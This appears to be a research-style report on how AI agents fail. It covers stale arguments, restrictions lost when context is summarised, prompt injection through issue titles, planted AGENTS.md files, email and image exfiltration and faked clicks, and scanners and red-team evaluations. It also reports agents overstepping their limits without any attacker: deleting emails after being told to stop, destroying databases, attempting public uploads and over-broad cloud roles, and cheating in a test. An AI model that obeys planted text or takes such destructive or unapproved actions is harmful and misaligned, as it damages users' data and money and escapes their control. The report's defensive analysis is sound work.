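All ten agents failed every case involving changed data or expiry. Seven also failed all the layout cases, because they clicked at screen coordinates where a different element had since appeared. Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use resisted the layout changes because they specified the page element by name. If the element had moved, the click still reached it, and if it had disappeared, the click usually failed harmlessly. Naming the element did not help when the "buy" button stayed in place and the price next to it changed.

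These results show that the weakness is general, but they give little evidence of how often it causes harm on the ordinary web. The researchers scheduled the changes on the test pages, and they judged some of the real cases by a very strict standard. On Yahoo Finance, for example, an agent failed if it reported a share price that had changed while it was composing the answer. Few users would mind that unless the agent traded on the old price.

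### Validation just before the click

Jiang and colleagues also built a safeguard that checks whether the page has changed immediately before each action. When the agent observes the page, the safeguard attaches two monitors built into every modern browser. One tracks changes to the page's elements, their text, and important attributes such as whether a button is disabled. The other tracks changes in the size of visible elements. The monitors log any changes while the model decides what to do. If the log is empty when the agent is ready to act, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the safeguard cancels the action and tells the user that the page has changed.

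The researchers added the safeguard to OpenAI's sample agent and ran each of the 14 cases ten times. Without it, every case led to a wrong action, even when the prompt warned the agent to watch for page updates. The safeguard prevented all of these wrong actions and added less than 0.05 seconds to each step.

A gap of about 0.13 seconds remains between the final check and the click. In a simplified model, an attacker's best chance of making a change during that gap is the length of the gap divided by the spread in the agent's planning times. If planning takes between 10 and 15 seconds, the chance is 0.13 ÷ 5, or 2.6%. In 2,000 real attempts using two timing strategies, deliberate changes landed in the gap five times.

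False alarms are probably the bigger practical problem. Advertisements and other widgets change constantly without affecting the agent's task, and the safeguard may stop the agent each time. The tests counted wrong actions but not completed tasks, so they don't show how much work an agent would still finish on a busy page. The monitors also can't detect a change that the page doesn't display, such as a price that has gone up on the seller's server while the old one is still on screen.

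A complete solution would need help from browser makers. Jiang and colleagues propose that an agent could submit a click with a condition attached, such as the button's identity and position, and the browser would carry out the click only if the condition still held. This would work like a version check for web pages.

### Blindness to elapsed time

Version checks and page monitors run when the agent acts. An agent could avoid many stale arguments earlier by noticing that its information is old and checking it again. But a model has no clock of its own, and a tool result from last week looks the same in its context as one from a minute ago.

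*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) introduces TicToc, a test of whether models call a tool again when people think they should. It covers 76 scenarios in which information changes slowly (airline baggage rules), moderately fast (hotel availability) or very fast (share prices). GPT-4o wrote conversations for each scenario from hand-written examples, and the researchers kept 1,864 of the conversations after filtering. Each conversation ends with a question that the agent could answer from an earlier tool result or by calling the tool again.

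Each conversation has three versions that differ only in how much time passes before the last question. The gaps average three seconds, three minutes and three hours for share prices, and three minutes, three days and three months for baggage rules. At least five people judged each version, and the researchers kept the 3,016 versions on which the judges clearly agreed.

The score averages two rates, so that a model can't do well by always calling the tool:

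*alignment = ½ × (share of "look again" cases in which the model called the tool + share of "answer directly" cases in which it did not)*

A model that always calls the tool, never calls it, or guesses at random scores about 50%. Cheng and colleagues tested 18 models, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and open models from the Qwen, Llama and Ministral families. Without timestamps, the best score was just over 55%, as expected when a model receives identical input for all three versions of a conversation. With a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65%.

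When messages had timestamps, most models called tools more often in all cases, including those where people saw no need. They also called tools more often in longer conversations, even when the elapsed time was similar, which suggests that they used the number of messages to estimate how much time had passed. The Qwen3 models mentioned a timestamp in their written reasoning in fewer than 4% of cases. Giving models the elapsed time directly, so that they didn't have to calculate it from the timestamps, improved scores by at most four percentage points.

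A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had almost no effect. Detailed instructions with examples helped o3 and o4-mini considerably but did little for most of the other models. Further training on the human judgements worked best. The researchers trained five small open models on 50 of the scenarios and tested them on the other 26, and all five improved greatly. Newer models have replaced those in the study and may do better, particularly if their developers have trained them for this.

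Checking again helps only if the agent uses what it finds. According to *STT-Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which conditions change during the task, one of the main failures was that models stuck to their original plan after conditions changed. They repeated the same tool calls with similar arguments, such as a route that was now blocked, even though the tool results already showed the problem.

### Saved memories and uncertain results

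Facts that an agent saved in an earlier session can go out of date without anyone telling the agent. Suppose an agent has saved a user's delivery address in Leeds, and the user later mentions starting a job in Lisbon and looking for a school there. The user never says that the address is wrong, but if the agent then sends a parcel to Leeds, it has probably used a stale argument.

*STALE* (2026) tests such cases with 400 scenarios in which new information undermines an old memory without explicitly contradicting it. Models that recognised a memory as outdated did not always apply the new information, so an agent might agree that the user has moved and still fill in the old address. Models did badly when a request assumed the old fact was still true, as in "send it to my place in Leeds", and when one change made several other memories obsolete. A memory system that checked for conflicts whenever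 it saved new information did substantially better.

An agent's record of its own actions can also be out of date. A payment may go through but its confirmation get lost, so the agent receives an error and pays again, using the same arguments that were correct the first time. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes a wrapper around the tool that checks whether the intended result already exists before allowing a retry. The wrapper improved reliability without any change to the model. The check needs an up-to-date source, because some systems answer from copies that lag behind the original, and a lagging copy would not show the payment.

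### Restrictions that drop out of the context

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long task approaches the limit, most agent software has a model summarise the work so far, discards the original text and continues from the summary. This process, called compaction, usually preserves the goal and the progress, but it may lose a restriction that the user stated at the beginning.

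In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. The agent began deleting emails and ignored several messages telling it to stop. Willison (2026) quotes her as explaining that the instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, during which the agent lost the instruction. The list of emails may have been fine as a suggestion, and became a harmful argument only when the agent passed it to a delete command. A version check would not have helped, since the mailbox had not changed.

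This explanation comes from one user, but experiments have reproduced the effect. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b a similar inbox and the same kind of restriction. The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the restriction.

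In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested seven models on rules such as "never send email outside the company". No model broke a rule that was still in its context, but after the context was compacted into a summary, the models broke rules in 30% of runs. They committed no violations when the summary kept the rule. Violations depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it. GLM-5.1 followed the rules in every run after compaction in the main test, but broke them in 53% of runs in a separate experiment where it worked from summaries by a DeepSeek model.

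How often restrictions disappear varies widely between studies. Wang and colleagues inserted restrictions into long conversations and mostly used open models to write the summaries. In their main tests, an average of only 17% survived. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real coding sessions and found that 81% of the users' instructions survived. In these sessions, which are better evidence of what users experience, summaries lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover the first kind from the files it has already written, whereas an instruction like "don't touch the billing code" may exist only in the conversation.

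Repeated compaction loses more constraints because each summary builds on the one before. In a programming test with three rules, the first summary dropped about one rule on average and the tenth dropped about two, even though the models had explicit instructions to keep constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.5 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.7. Agents also cheated in this test, but the lost rules don't explain why, since the cheating started before the first compaction.

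The most direct remedy is to store restrictions outside the summary. Agent software commonly preserves the system message, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and Chen found that rules placed there did not decay. Reinserting the other rules after every compaction took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero. In the inbox experiment, repeating the restriction was less effective, reducing the sessions with unapproved deletions from 30 to 13. In those 13 sessions, the agent deleted the emails even though the user's instruction was in its context.

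## What damage can shell, file, browser and messaging tools do?

An agent that has lost a restriction can empty a mailbox only if one of its tools deletes emails. If its tools can only read them, the worst result is a bad suggestion. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, researchers at the security company Forcepoint likewise see a low risk from planted text when an assistant can only summarise pages, but consider one that can send emails, run commands or make payments a high-impact target.

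Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a 0-to-10 scale for such damage. An action such as overwriting a scratch file scores 0 if the user can fully reverse it and it affects only the local workspace. Deleting rows from a company's live database scores 7. Irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code, scores 10. The score depends on how much an action affects and whether anyone can undo it, and common tools differ on both.

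| Tool | Authority-bearing argument | Worst outcome | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | The whole command, including its options | An outsider's code runs with all of the user's access | Backups may restore files, but not the secrecy of copied data |
| Files | The path | Files disappear, or a changed setting alters what the agent does later | Usually, if earlier versions exist and someone notices in time |
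| Browser | The web address, the element to click, and form entries such as an amount or payee | The agent spends money or gives away access in the user's name | Sometimes, for orders and card payments |
| Messages and web requests | The recipient or web address | Private data reaches an outsider | No |

Published cases vary in what they prove. They include attacks in the wild, researchers' demonstrations, and accidents, which involve no attacker. An attack is in the wild if someone targeted real users or planted text where real agents may read it, whether or not it worked. A demonstration shows that an attack is possible, usually under conditions the researchers chose.

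### Shell commands

A shell is a program that runs text commands on a computer. Unless restricted, an agent's command has the same access as the user who started the agent. It can read the user's documents, use saved passwords, delete folders, and download and run other software. In October 2025, Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* demonstrated on three popular agents that approving a command by name does not limit what its options can do.

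Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers install from npm, a public registry of JavaScript software. On 17 February 2026 an attacker used a stolen publishing token, a credential for releasing new versions, to put an altered version of Cline on npm. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the only change was that installing Cline also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent. The altered version stayed available for about eight hours.

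The attacker got the token through prompt injection, according to an account quoted in LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). Cline used an AI bot to sort new GitHub issues, and the attacker put text in an issue's title that the bot carried out as an instruction. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* (2026) credits the security researcher Adnan Khan with identifying the flaw. Khan had reported it privately, received no response, and published it on 9 February, eight days before the attack, according to *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026).

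Developers downloaded the altered version about 4,000 times. Fewer machines may have been affected than LWN's headline suggests, because one machine can download a package more than once. Cline found no malicious code in the release, so the known damage was an unwanted program with extensive access to the user's system. An attacker with the same token could have distributed something much worse. These developers had not given the sorting bot a task and could not have refused its actions.

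A shell command can also contain an outdated value that nobody planted. Many websites now publish an llms.txt file to help AI agents read the site. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* describes a study of 8,265 such files on 6,214 domains belonging to large companies, technology firms and defence contractors. On 120 of the domains, about 2%, the files named software packages or web domains that nobody had registered. Possible reasons include typing errors, renamed or abandoned packages, and documentation made up by an AI.

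As a demonstration, the researchers registered some of these names and published packages that sent back a signal when installed. The first signal from a Fortune 500 company arrived in less than an hour, and a few dozen more followed. The agents that installed the packages included Claude, Codex and Nous Research's Hermes.

If someone had renamed or abandoned a package, its old name was a stale argument. A version check on the documentation would not have caught this, because the text still had the same name, but strangers could now register it. The agent would need to check who publishes the package now and whether the website's owner meant to refer to that publisher's package.

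### Files

A file tool can be safe or dangerous depending on the path it is given. Adam and colleagues contrast writing a test into the project folder, which is fine, with writing to the user's shell configuration file, which probably isn't. The tool's code is identical in both cases, so nobody can judge the call without seeing the path.

Deleting a folder at a reasonable-looking path can also delete files stored elsewhere. This can happen on Windows if the program follows junctions, which are links that make a folder stored in one place appear inside another. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes a 2026 accident to this kind of error. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* identifies the agent as Claude Code but describes the deletion as alleged.

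A user can often restore an overwritten document from an earlier version. Damage to an instruction or configuration file can be harder to trace, because it may appear only when a program next reads the file. The text of a file is normally a content argument, but in an instruction file it also carries authority, because it can determine which commands the agent runs in its next session.

KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) explains that coding agents read AGENTS.md files from the folder they start in and treat the contents as instructions for the job. The coding tools Codex and Cursor both use AGENTS.md. Claude Code has its own equivalent, CLAUDE.md, but since September 2026 it has also read AGENTS.md when a folder contains no CLAUDE.md. Following these files is useful in a project folder that the user controls, but risky in the Downloads folder, where the browser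 saves files from the web.

In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reported an attack in the wild that used an AGENTS.md file. The company's monitoring software had stopped a customer's coding agent from installing a known malicious package, and no malicious code ran. The agent was following the file, which was in the Downloads folder and disguised as ordinary engineering notes. The file was designed to make the agent rewrite its own configuration, after which the attacker could run code on the machine or obtain the agent's login token.

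Forever Security could not determine how the file got into the customer's folder, according to *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026). A website could have planted it, since the company demonstrated a web page that saved a similar file there without the user's approval. Operating systems usually warn users before running a program downloaded from the web. They give no such warning for a text file, although an agent that follows it may do as much damage as a program would.

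Forever Security then ran the customer's file on Codex inside an isolated virtual machine, and the whole attack worked. The company also reproduced the attack on Claude Code. *A web page can drop AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md into ~/Downloads* (rulestack, 2026) reports that Codex followed the planted instructions in over 90% of attempts and Claude Code in about half. Forever Security sells monitoring for AI agents, and KIberblick notes that nobody has independently checked its figures.

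The company's estimate of how many people are exposed is also unclear. It reports in one place that about half of its customers run a coding agent inside the Downloads folder, but in another that half of the companies it measured had employees using these assistants, which is a much weaker claim.

Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows AGENTS.md is doing what its developers intended. But developers could change that behavior, for example by making the agent ignore instruction files in the Downloads folder or ask the user before following one in an unfamiliar place. David advises users never to start an agent in Downloads or any other folder they don't control, and to treat instruction files like code they are about to run.

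### Browsers

A browser agent can act inside accounts where the user is already logged in. A shop or bank may be unable to tell the agent's click from the user's. In the demonstration by Choi and colleagues, one wrong button identifier made an agent click "buy" when the user had asked for a summary of reviews. A wrong entry in a payment form could send money to a stranger.

Anthropic hired an outside company to test agents with tools that included control of the Chrome browser. According to Anthropic, a successful attack in these tests would have led to irreversible actions in real use, such as leaking sensitive data, committing financial fraud or phishing for passwords.

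Perplexity hired Trail of Bits to test Comet, its browser with a built-in AI assistant, before launch. The testers used four prompt injection techniques to get the assistant to extract private information from a user's Gmail account. The user only had to be logged in to Gmail, and the planted text could be on an unrelated web page.

A browser agent can also be attacked without planted text. In July 2026, The Next Web reported that Manifold Security had demonstrated such an attack on Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Claude operate the browser. The extension starts certain built-in tasks when the user clicks, but doesn't check whether the click is real. Another extension can fake the click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. This is harder to carry out than planting text on a web page, because the user must have installed the malicious extension.

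Manifold rates the flaw as high severity under default settings and critical if the user has switched on "Act without asking", because Claude then reads the data without notifying the user. The company reported the flaw to Anthropic in May and found that it could still be exploited eight releases later. Training the model to resist planted instructions would not fix the flaw, because the request looks genuine.

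Attackers have also planted web pages to make agents spend money. Forcepoint found a page with the full details of a PayPal transaction, written for agents that can make payments. Another page was meant to direct payments to a donation link. In July 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to push agents into cryptocurrency payments. These pages do not by themselves show that any agent paid.

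A user may be able to cancel an order or dispute a card payment, but usually can't reverse a cryptocurrency payment. If the agent has revealed a password, the user can change it, though an attacker may already have used it.

### Messages and web requests

An email tool sends data out, and a tool that fetches web pages can too, even if its developers describe it as read-only.

To fetch a page, the agent's software has to send the web address to the server that hosts the site. The address can include other information, as it often does with the terms someone types into a search engine, and the server's owner can record the full address of every request. If planted text gets a model to put a private detail into an address on the attacker's site, the attacker receives that detail as soon as the tool requests the page, even if the page doesn't exist.

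A model can also leak data without a tool call, by including a web image in its answer and putting the data in the image's address. If the chat application loads images automatically, it sends the data to the server when it requests the image.

The security company Aim Security used this route in EchoLeak, a demonstration it published in June 2025. EchoLeak targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's work emails and documents. An outsider sent the user an email with planted text. When the user later asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot could retrieve that email along with internal documents and place private data in the address of an image. The user's browser then requested the image without a click.

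Microsoft rated the vulnerability critical and fixed it on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install anything. It reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack against customers. The fix closed this leak but didn't solve the underlying problem that a model reads outside text and private documents in the same context.

The developer Simon Willison calls the combination behind such leaks the "lethal trifecta". As The Next Web explains, an agent has it when it can read private data, reads untrusted content, and can send information out. A single planted message can then be enough to leak the user's secrets. EchoLeak had all three, because Copilot could read internal documents, it read a stranger's email, and the browser's image request carried the data out.

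Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of leak:

- If the agent reads only public material, it has no private data to leak.
- If it reads only the user's own documents, outsiders can't plant instructions, provided that the documents contain no outside text.
- If it can read everything but cannot send messages or make web requests, an attacker may distort its answer but can't receive the data.

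Developers often find it hard to remove any of the three, because useful assistants tend to need them all. According to The Next Web, connectors to services such as Gmail and Slack provide all three by default. During PromptArmor's six-week study, suppliers added 1,686 tools to connectors already in use. Dropbox's connector grew from 8 tools to 24, and the number of its tools that could destroy data rose from none to four.

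A search query can also send private information to more places than the user expects. If someone searches their meetings through the Zoom connector, Zoom may pass the query to any of ten outside AI services. A query containing a client's name or a medical detail leaves the system where the user typed it, even though no attacker is involved.

The trifecta is a test for data leaks and doesn't cover all the damage an agent can do. An agent with no access to private data can still delete a folder because of an instruction on a web page. An agent can also leak data without reading untrusted content, as Claude 4.5 Haiku did in Adam and colleagues' example when it published a private key.

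### Damage without an attacker

Anthropic gives three examples of dangerous actions that Claude attempted inside the company without any attacker. Anthropic's staff use Claude Code in auto mode, in which a classifier, an automated check, reviews tool calls before they run. It stopped all three actions:

- *A report headed for a public site.* Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site.
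- *A mass process kill.* During a long session, Claude tried to stop processes on about two thousand pods, which are small units that run software in a computer cluster. It also queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of graphics processors in the middle of training jobs.
- *An over-broad cloud role.* A user asked for read-only access to billing information. Claude chose a role that would have given full administrative control of the cloud account.

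In the billing case, the user wanted to grant access, but Claude picked the wrong role. In the upload case, the right report went to the wrong destination. A filter for planted instructions would have found nothing in either case.

Publishing the report would have been the hardest to undo, because someone could have copied it before Anthropic took it down. An administrator can withdraw an excessive cloud role, but that fixes the problem only if nobody has already misused it. Anthropic chose these examples to promote auto mode, and they don't show how often such mistakes happen.

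The company also examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, and had a model grade the harm in each one. Among flagged sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained an action that scored at least 7 for harm and that the user had not explicitly requested. In auto mode, 2.4% did. Ordinary sessions presumably contain less harm than flagged ones, so neither figure is a general accident rate. The two groups of users may also have given Claude different kinds of work.

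In other accidents, nothing stopped the agent. In April 2026, one destroyed three months of customer data at the software company PocketOS in nine seconds. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that the company's founder, Jer Crane, held the coding tool Cursor and the model Claude Opus responsible, while many people online blamed Crane. Both sides may be partly right, because an agent can make a bad decision and a company can give it far more access than its task requires.

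Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that in July Claude Opus 5 destroyed a live database it had mistaken for a test database. Backups restored only part of the data. The operation is routine on a test database, and it did this damage because its argument identified the live one. Antipov describes the accident as a lesson in the harm unlimited permissions can cause.

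Agents can damage more than databases. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped the finished season of a television show. The edit had taken months, and the show could not air.

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells data security products, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. The count suggests that the individual stories are part of a wider problem, but nobody can calculate an accident rate without knowing how many agents were running and what they were doing.

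### Criminal use in 2026

Criminals are clearly interested in attacking agents, but there is much less evidence that they succeed. In *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes text planted on real websites to get agents to destroy data, make unauthorised payments or leak sensitive information. Unit 42 rates severity by what the attacker intended, so a page can receive the highest rating even if no agent has ever followed its instructions.

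Unit 42's most detailed case is a scam advertisement for "military glasses". The page contained hidden text meant to persuade an AI ad-review system to approve the advertisement. Unit 42 calls this the first reported real-world attack of its kind, but knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack has worked against a review system in use. It also concludes that attackers are "actively" weaponising indirect prompt injection, which its examples support as far as attempts are concerned.

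Google found even less sophistication when it searched the public web. It saw few of the advanced data-theft techniques that researchers had published in 2025, and thought the instructions to delete files were unlikely to work. Forcepoint found the same planted wording on several domains, which it took as a sign of organised tools. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes advertisements on closed criminal forums for software that carries out these attacks by planting text in emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month. Calendar invitations are especially useful to attackers because some calendars add them before the user accepts, and an assistant may then read them while summarising the user's day.

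Proofpoint, an email security company, considers these tools experimental and doubts that one of its PDF examples would work as the seller intended. It suggests most criminals have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well. Google expects more attacks as agents become more capable and automation makes attacks cheaper.

Criminals can also distribute harmful tools directly instead of planting text for an agent to read. Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*, reports that the security company ESET found a big rise in suspicious and malicious toolsets. Installing a malicious toolset puts the attacker's tools inside the agent's software.

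The Cline attack is the strongest evidence in these reports that planted text has caused harm outside a test. Text in an issue title led to about 4,000 downloads of an altered program, although that program delivered no malicious code. In Forever Security's case, someone targeted a real user, but Forever Security's software stopped the agent in time. The accidents at PocketOS and elsewhere destroyed more data than any confirmed prompt injection attack among these cases.

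That comparison may understate criminal activity, because a leaked document is harder to notice than a deleted database. The original document stays in place, and the agent may report that its task went well. Victims may never discover a theft, and companies that discover one have reasons not to disclose it, so the small number of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence that thefts are rare.

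## How often do current models act on planted text?

Controlled tests can measure how often agents act on planted text, but incident reports can't, because nobody counts the planted messages that agents read and ignore. The newest models do well in these tests. In an evaluation published in August 2026, planted text worked against the latest Claude models in about one in a thousand attempts, even without extra safeguards, and against one OpenAI model in almost one in five. Later that month, a researcher reported an attack on Claude Code that worked four times in five. These results are compatible because the evaluation used attacks tuned to an older model, while the researcher built a new attack specifically for Claude Code.

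To defend against planted instructions, developers train the model to ignore instructions in the material it reads, and they scan tool results for planted text.

### Training the model

Developers train a model to resist injection with practice tasks in which a tool result contains planted text. They reward the runs in which the model finishes the user's task and ignores the planted instruction. After enough practice, the model responds differently to a request in an email than to the same request from the user. Every application built on the model benefits from this protection.

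Developers can't teach the model to ignore every instruction in a tool result, because users ask agents to follow setup guides, answer the questions in an email or pay a bill, and an AGENTS.md file is useful only if the agent follows it. The same sentence can be an attack in one task and a legitimate instruction in another, and the model has to infer which it is from the user's request. This may partly explain why Ma and colleagues found attacks much more successful when the user hadn't specified the action.

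Training therefore lowers the chance that a model follows planted text, but it can't guarantee what the model will do with any particular message. *Beyond prompt injection*, an essay published by O'Reilly, objects that all such hardening rests on the assumption that a system is safe once its model is hard enough to fool, and recommends building systems on the opposite assumption.

That is good advice for agent designers, but the rate still matters, because the other safeguards have far less to catch when a model follows planted text once in a thousand attempts than when it does so once in five.

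### Scanning what the agent reads

Some scanners are separate models that classify the text, while others are probes that read the model's internal activity. Claude Code's auto mode uses a probe that runs on Anthropic's servers and checks web pages, files and other tool output. According to Anthropic, if something looks like an attempt to hijack Claude, the software adds a warning to the context before Claude receives the result.

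An attacker has to get past both the model and the scanner, and developers can update the scanner without retraining the model. Suppose the model follows 2% of planted instructions and the scanner fails to block 10% of them. If the two failures were independent, only 0.2% of attacks would succeed. They are probably related, since developers train both on known attacks and an unfamiliar trick may fool both. The real figure would then be between 0.2% and 2%.

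False alarms limit how strict a scanner can be. If ten of 100,000 tool results contained planted instructions, a scanner that caught nine of them but also flagged 1% of the harmless results would raise about 1,000 false alarms. Blocking every flagged result would deprive the agent of a lot of useful material, including articles about prompt injection that quote examples. Attaching a warning instead does less harm when the scanner is wrong, because the agent can still use the result. But it leaves the decision to the model that the attacker is trying to mislead.

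The evaluations below mostly test planted instructions, so their low rates are weak evidence about data injection, which Choi and colleagues found much more successful.

### Why a fixed set of attacks flatters a defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to get around a model's rules. Most had near-zero attack success rates in the papers that introduced them. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search and human attackers, and got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

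The title explains the difference. Attackers see a defence after its developer releases it, so they can study it and adjust their attacks based on the results. A fixed test set reverses the order, because its attacks were written before the defence existed. The developer may also have trained on those attacks or similar ones. A low attack success rate then shows that the defence stops existing attacks, but doesn't predict how well it will work against someone who targets it.

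The paper's results date from 2025, so they don't give a success rate for today's models. The paper set a standard for later tests, which developers have partly met. Some evaluations now keep their scenarios from the developer, repeat each attack many times, or use attackers who adapt to the model. Anthropic's August 2026 article on auto mode reports an evaluation whose scenarios were kept from Anthropic. Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote the paper, contributed to that article.

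### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to attack coding agents in 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times, for 720 attempts per model and setting. It tested the versions of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex current on 17 July 2026, and gave both the same tools for controlling the Chrome browser.

Each agent ran in two settings. In one, called auto mode in Claude Code and Auto-review in Codex, an automated check reviewed risky actions. The other removed that check, so the agent acted without approval.

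| Model | Setting | Attack success rate | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% | 0 of 720 for each model |
| Latest Claude models | No extra safeguards | 0.09% on average | About 2 of 2,160 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% | 42 of 720 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Full access | 19.03% | 137 of 720 |

The nonzero counts are calculated from percentages that Anthropic published. The figure of two in 2,160 is based on the assumption that the "latest models" are the same three that ran in auto mode.

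The Claude models resisted nearly every attack without auto mode, so auto mode had almost none left to stop. Both successful attacks occurred in runs without auto mode, but that would happen a quarter of the time even if auto mode had no effect. The evaluation is better evidence for OpenAI's safeguard, Auto-review, which cut successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol by about 70%. Even with Auto-review, GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than the Claude models did without auto mode.

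Success rates also differed between tasks where tools returned text and tasks where the agent worked from browser screenshots. Anthropic reports higher rates for OpenAI's models on the browser tasks.

### What zero in 720 can prove

A run of zeros doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no success in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

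*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n*

With 720 attempts, the upper bound is 0.42%, so a true rate of one in 240 could have produced the same result by chance.

But the attempts were probably not independent. Each scenario ran ten times, and an attack that fails against a model once will usually fail again. If all ten runs of a scenario always ended the same way, there would be only 72 separate observations and the bound would rise to 4.1%. The right figure lies between this and the bound that assumes independence. Testing three Claude models doesn't narrow that range much, because all three faced the same scenarios.

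Repetition also makes the OpenAI figures less certain. The 42 successes under Auto-review could come from 42 scenarios that each worked once, or from as few as five that worked nearly every time. The five would be much more useful to an attacker, who could reuse any of them once found. With full access, the 137 successes must come from at least 14 scenarios, so a few unlucky cases can't explain the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and the Claude models.

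All of these bounds allow for chance within one collection of attacks, but they don't cover kinds of attack that the collection left out.

### Who chose the attacks, and what they left out

Trajectory Labs optimised its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that it left out of the results. Anthropic notes that every model in the comparison therefore faced unfamiliar attacks. This makes the test fairer between models but easier than a real attack, because a real attacker can practise on Opus 5 itself. The choice could also have biased the comparison in either direction. Attacks tuned to one Claude model might work better on other Claude models than on GPT-5.6 Sol, or Anthropic might already have fixed the weaknesses they used.

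The evaluation also left out the safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI build into their Chrome extensions. Agents using those extensions may be safer than the results suggest, but an extension can also add new weaknesses, as the faked click in Claude for Chrome showed.

OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review about a week before Anthropic published its article, and Anthropic acknowledges that this could change the results. Both companies have since released newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol also ran at its maximum reasoning setting, while the Claude models ran at "high".

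Anthropic paid for the evaluation and used it to promote auto mode, so it had more reason to publish a favourable result than a poor one. Keeping the scenarios secret from its developers prevents one kind of bias, but not bias in which results get published. The article also gives no utility figure for these runs.

A member of the Anthropic team suggested that the article should have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison, who coined the phrase, replied that he would love to believe it.

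### An attack designed for auto mode

*Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 27 August 2026) describes an attack by security researcher Johann Rehberger. He got Claude Code to download an archive and then run ordinary-looking code. The agent didn't notice that the code would also run a file from the archive. By his count, the attack worked 80% of the time.

In a few cases, auto mode made things worse. The agent tried to stop the harmful code, and auto mode blocked the attempt.

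Rehberger's 80% success rate doesn't contradict Trajectory Labs' zero in 720. Trajectory Labs measured how well attacks developed on an older model carried over to newer ones, while Rehberger needed to find only one attack that worked on this product. His figure doesn't measure how often a typical planted message succeeds, since he probably wouldn't have published an attack that failed.

The Trajectory Labs result is more relevant to a user who might run into a prank or a copied attack on a web page, while Rehberger's is more relevant to a company that skilled attackers have reason to target.

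### One attempt or two hundred

An attacker on the open web can reword a page after each failure and wait for the next agent to read it. A popular page can succeed without rewording. If 10,000 agents read it and each has a 0.09% chance of following the planted text, about nine will.

Anthropic reports results for repeated attempts in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. VentureBeat compared the figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

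In these tests, the same model was very resistant or easy to break depending on its tools and how long the attacker kept trying. Screens may be harder to defend because a screenshot combines an outsider's words and the site's own buttons in one picture, without the labelled fields of a text result. The coding environment was also restricted, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the screen.

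These figures also show that an attempt's chance of success depends heavily on the scenario. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one would succeed within ten attempts in 86% of cases, and within 200 attempts in practically all of them. The measured rate after 200 was only 78.6%. Every attempt must have failed in some scenarios, while in others one succeeded quickly. This variation is a good reason to take the 4.1% bound on the Trajectory Labs result seriously.

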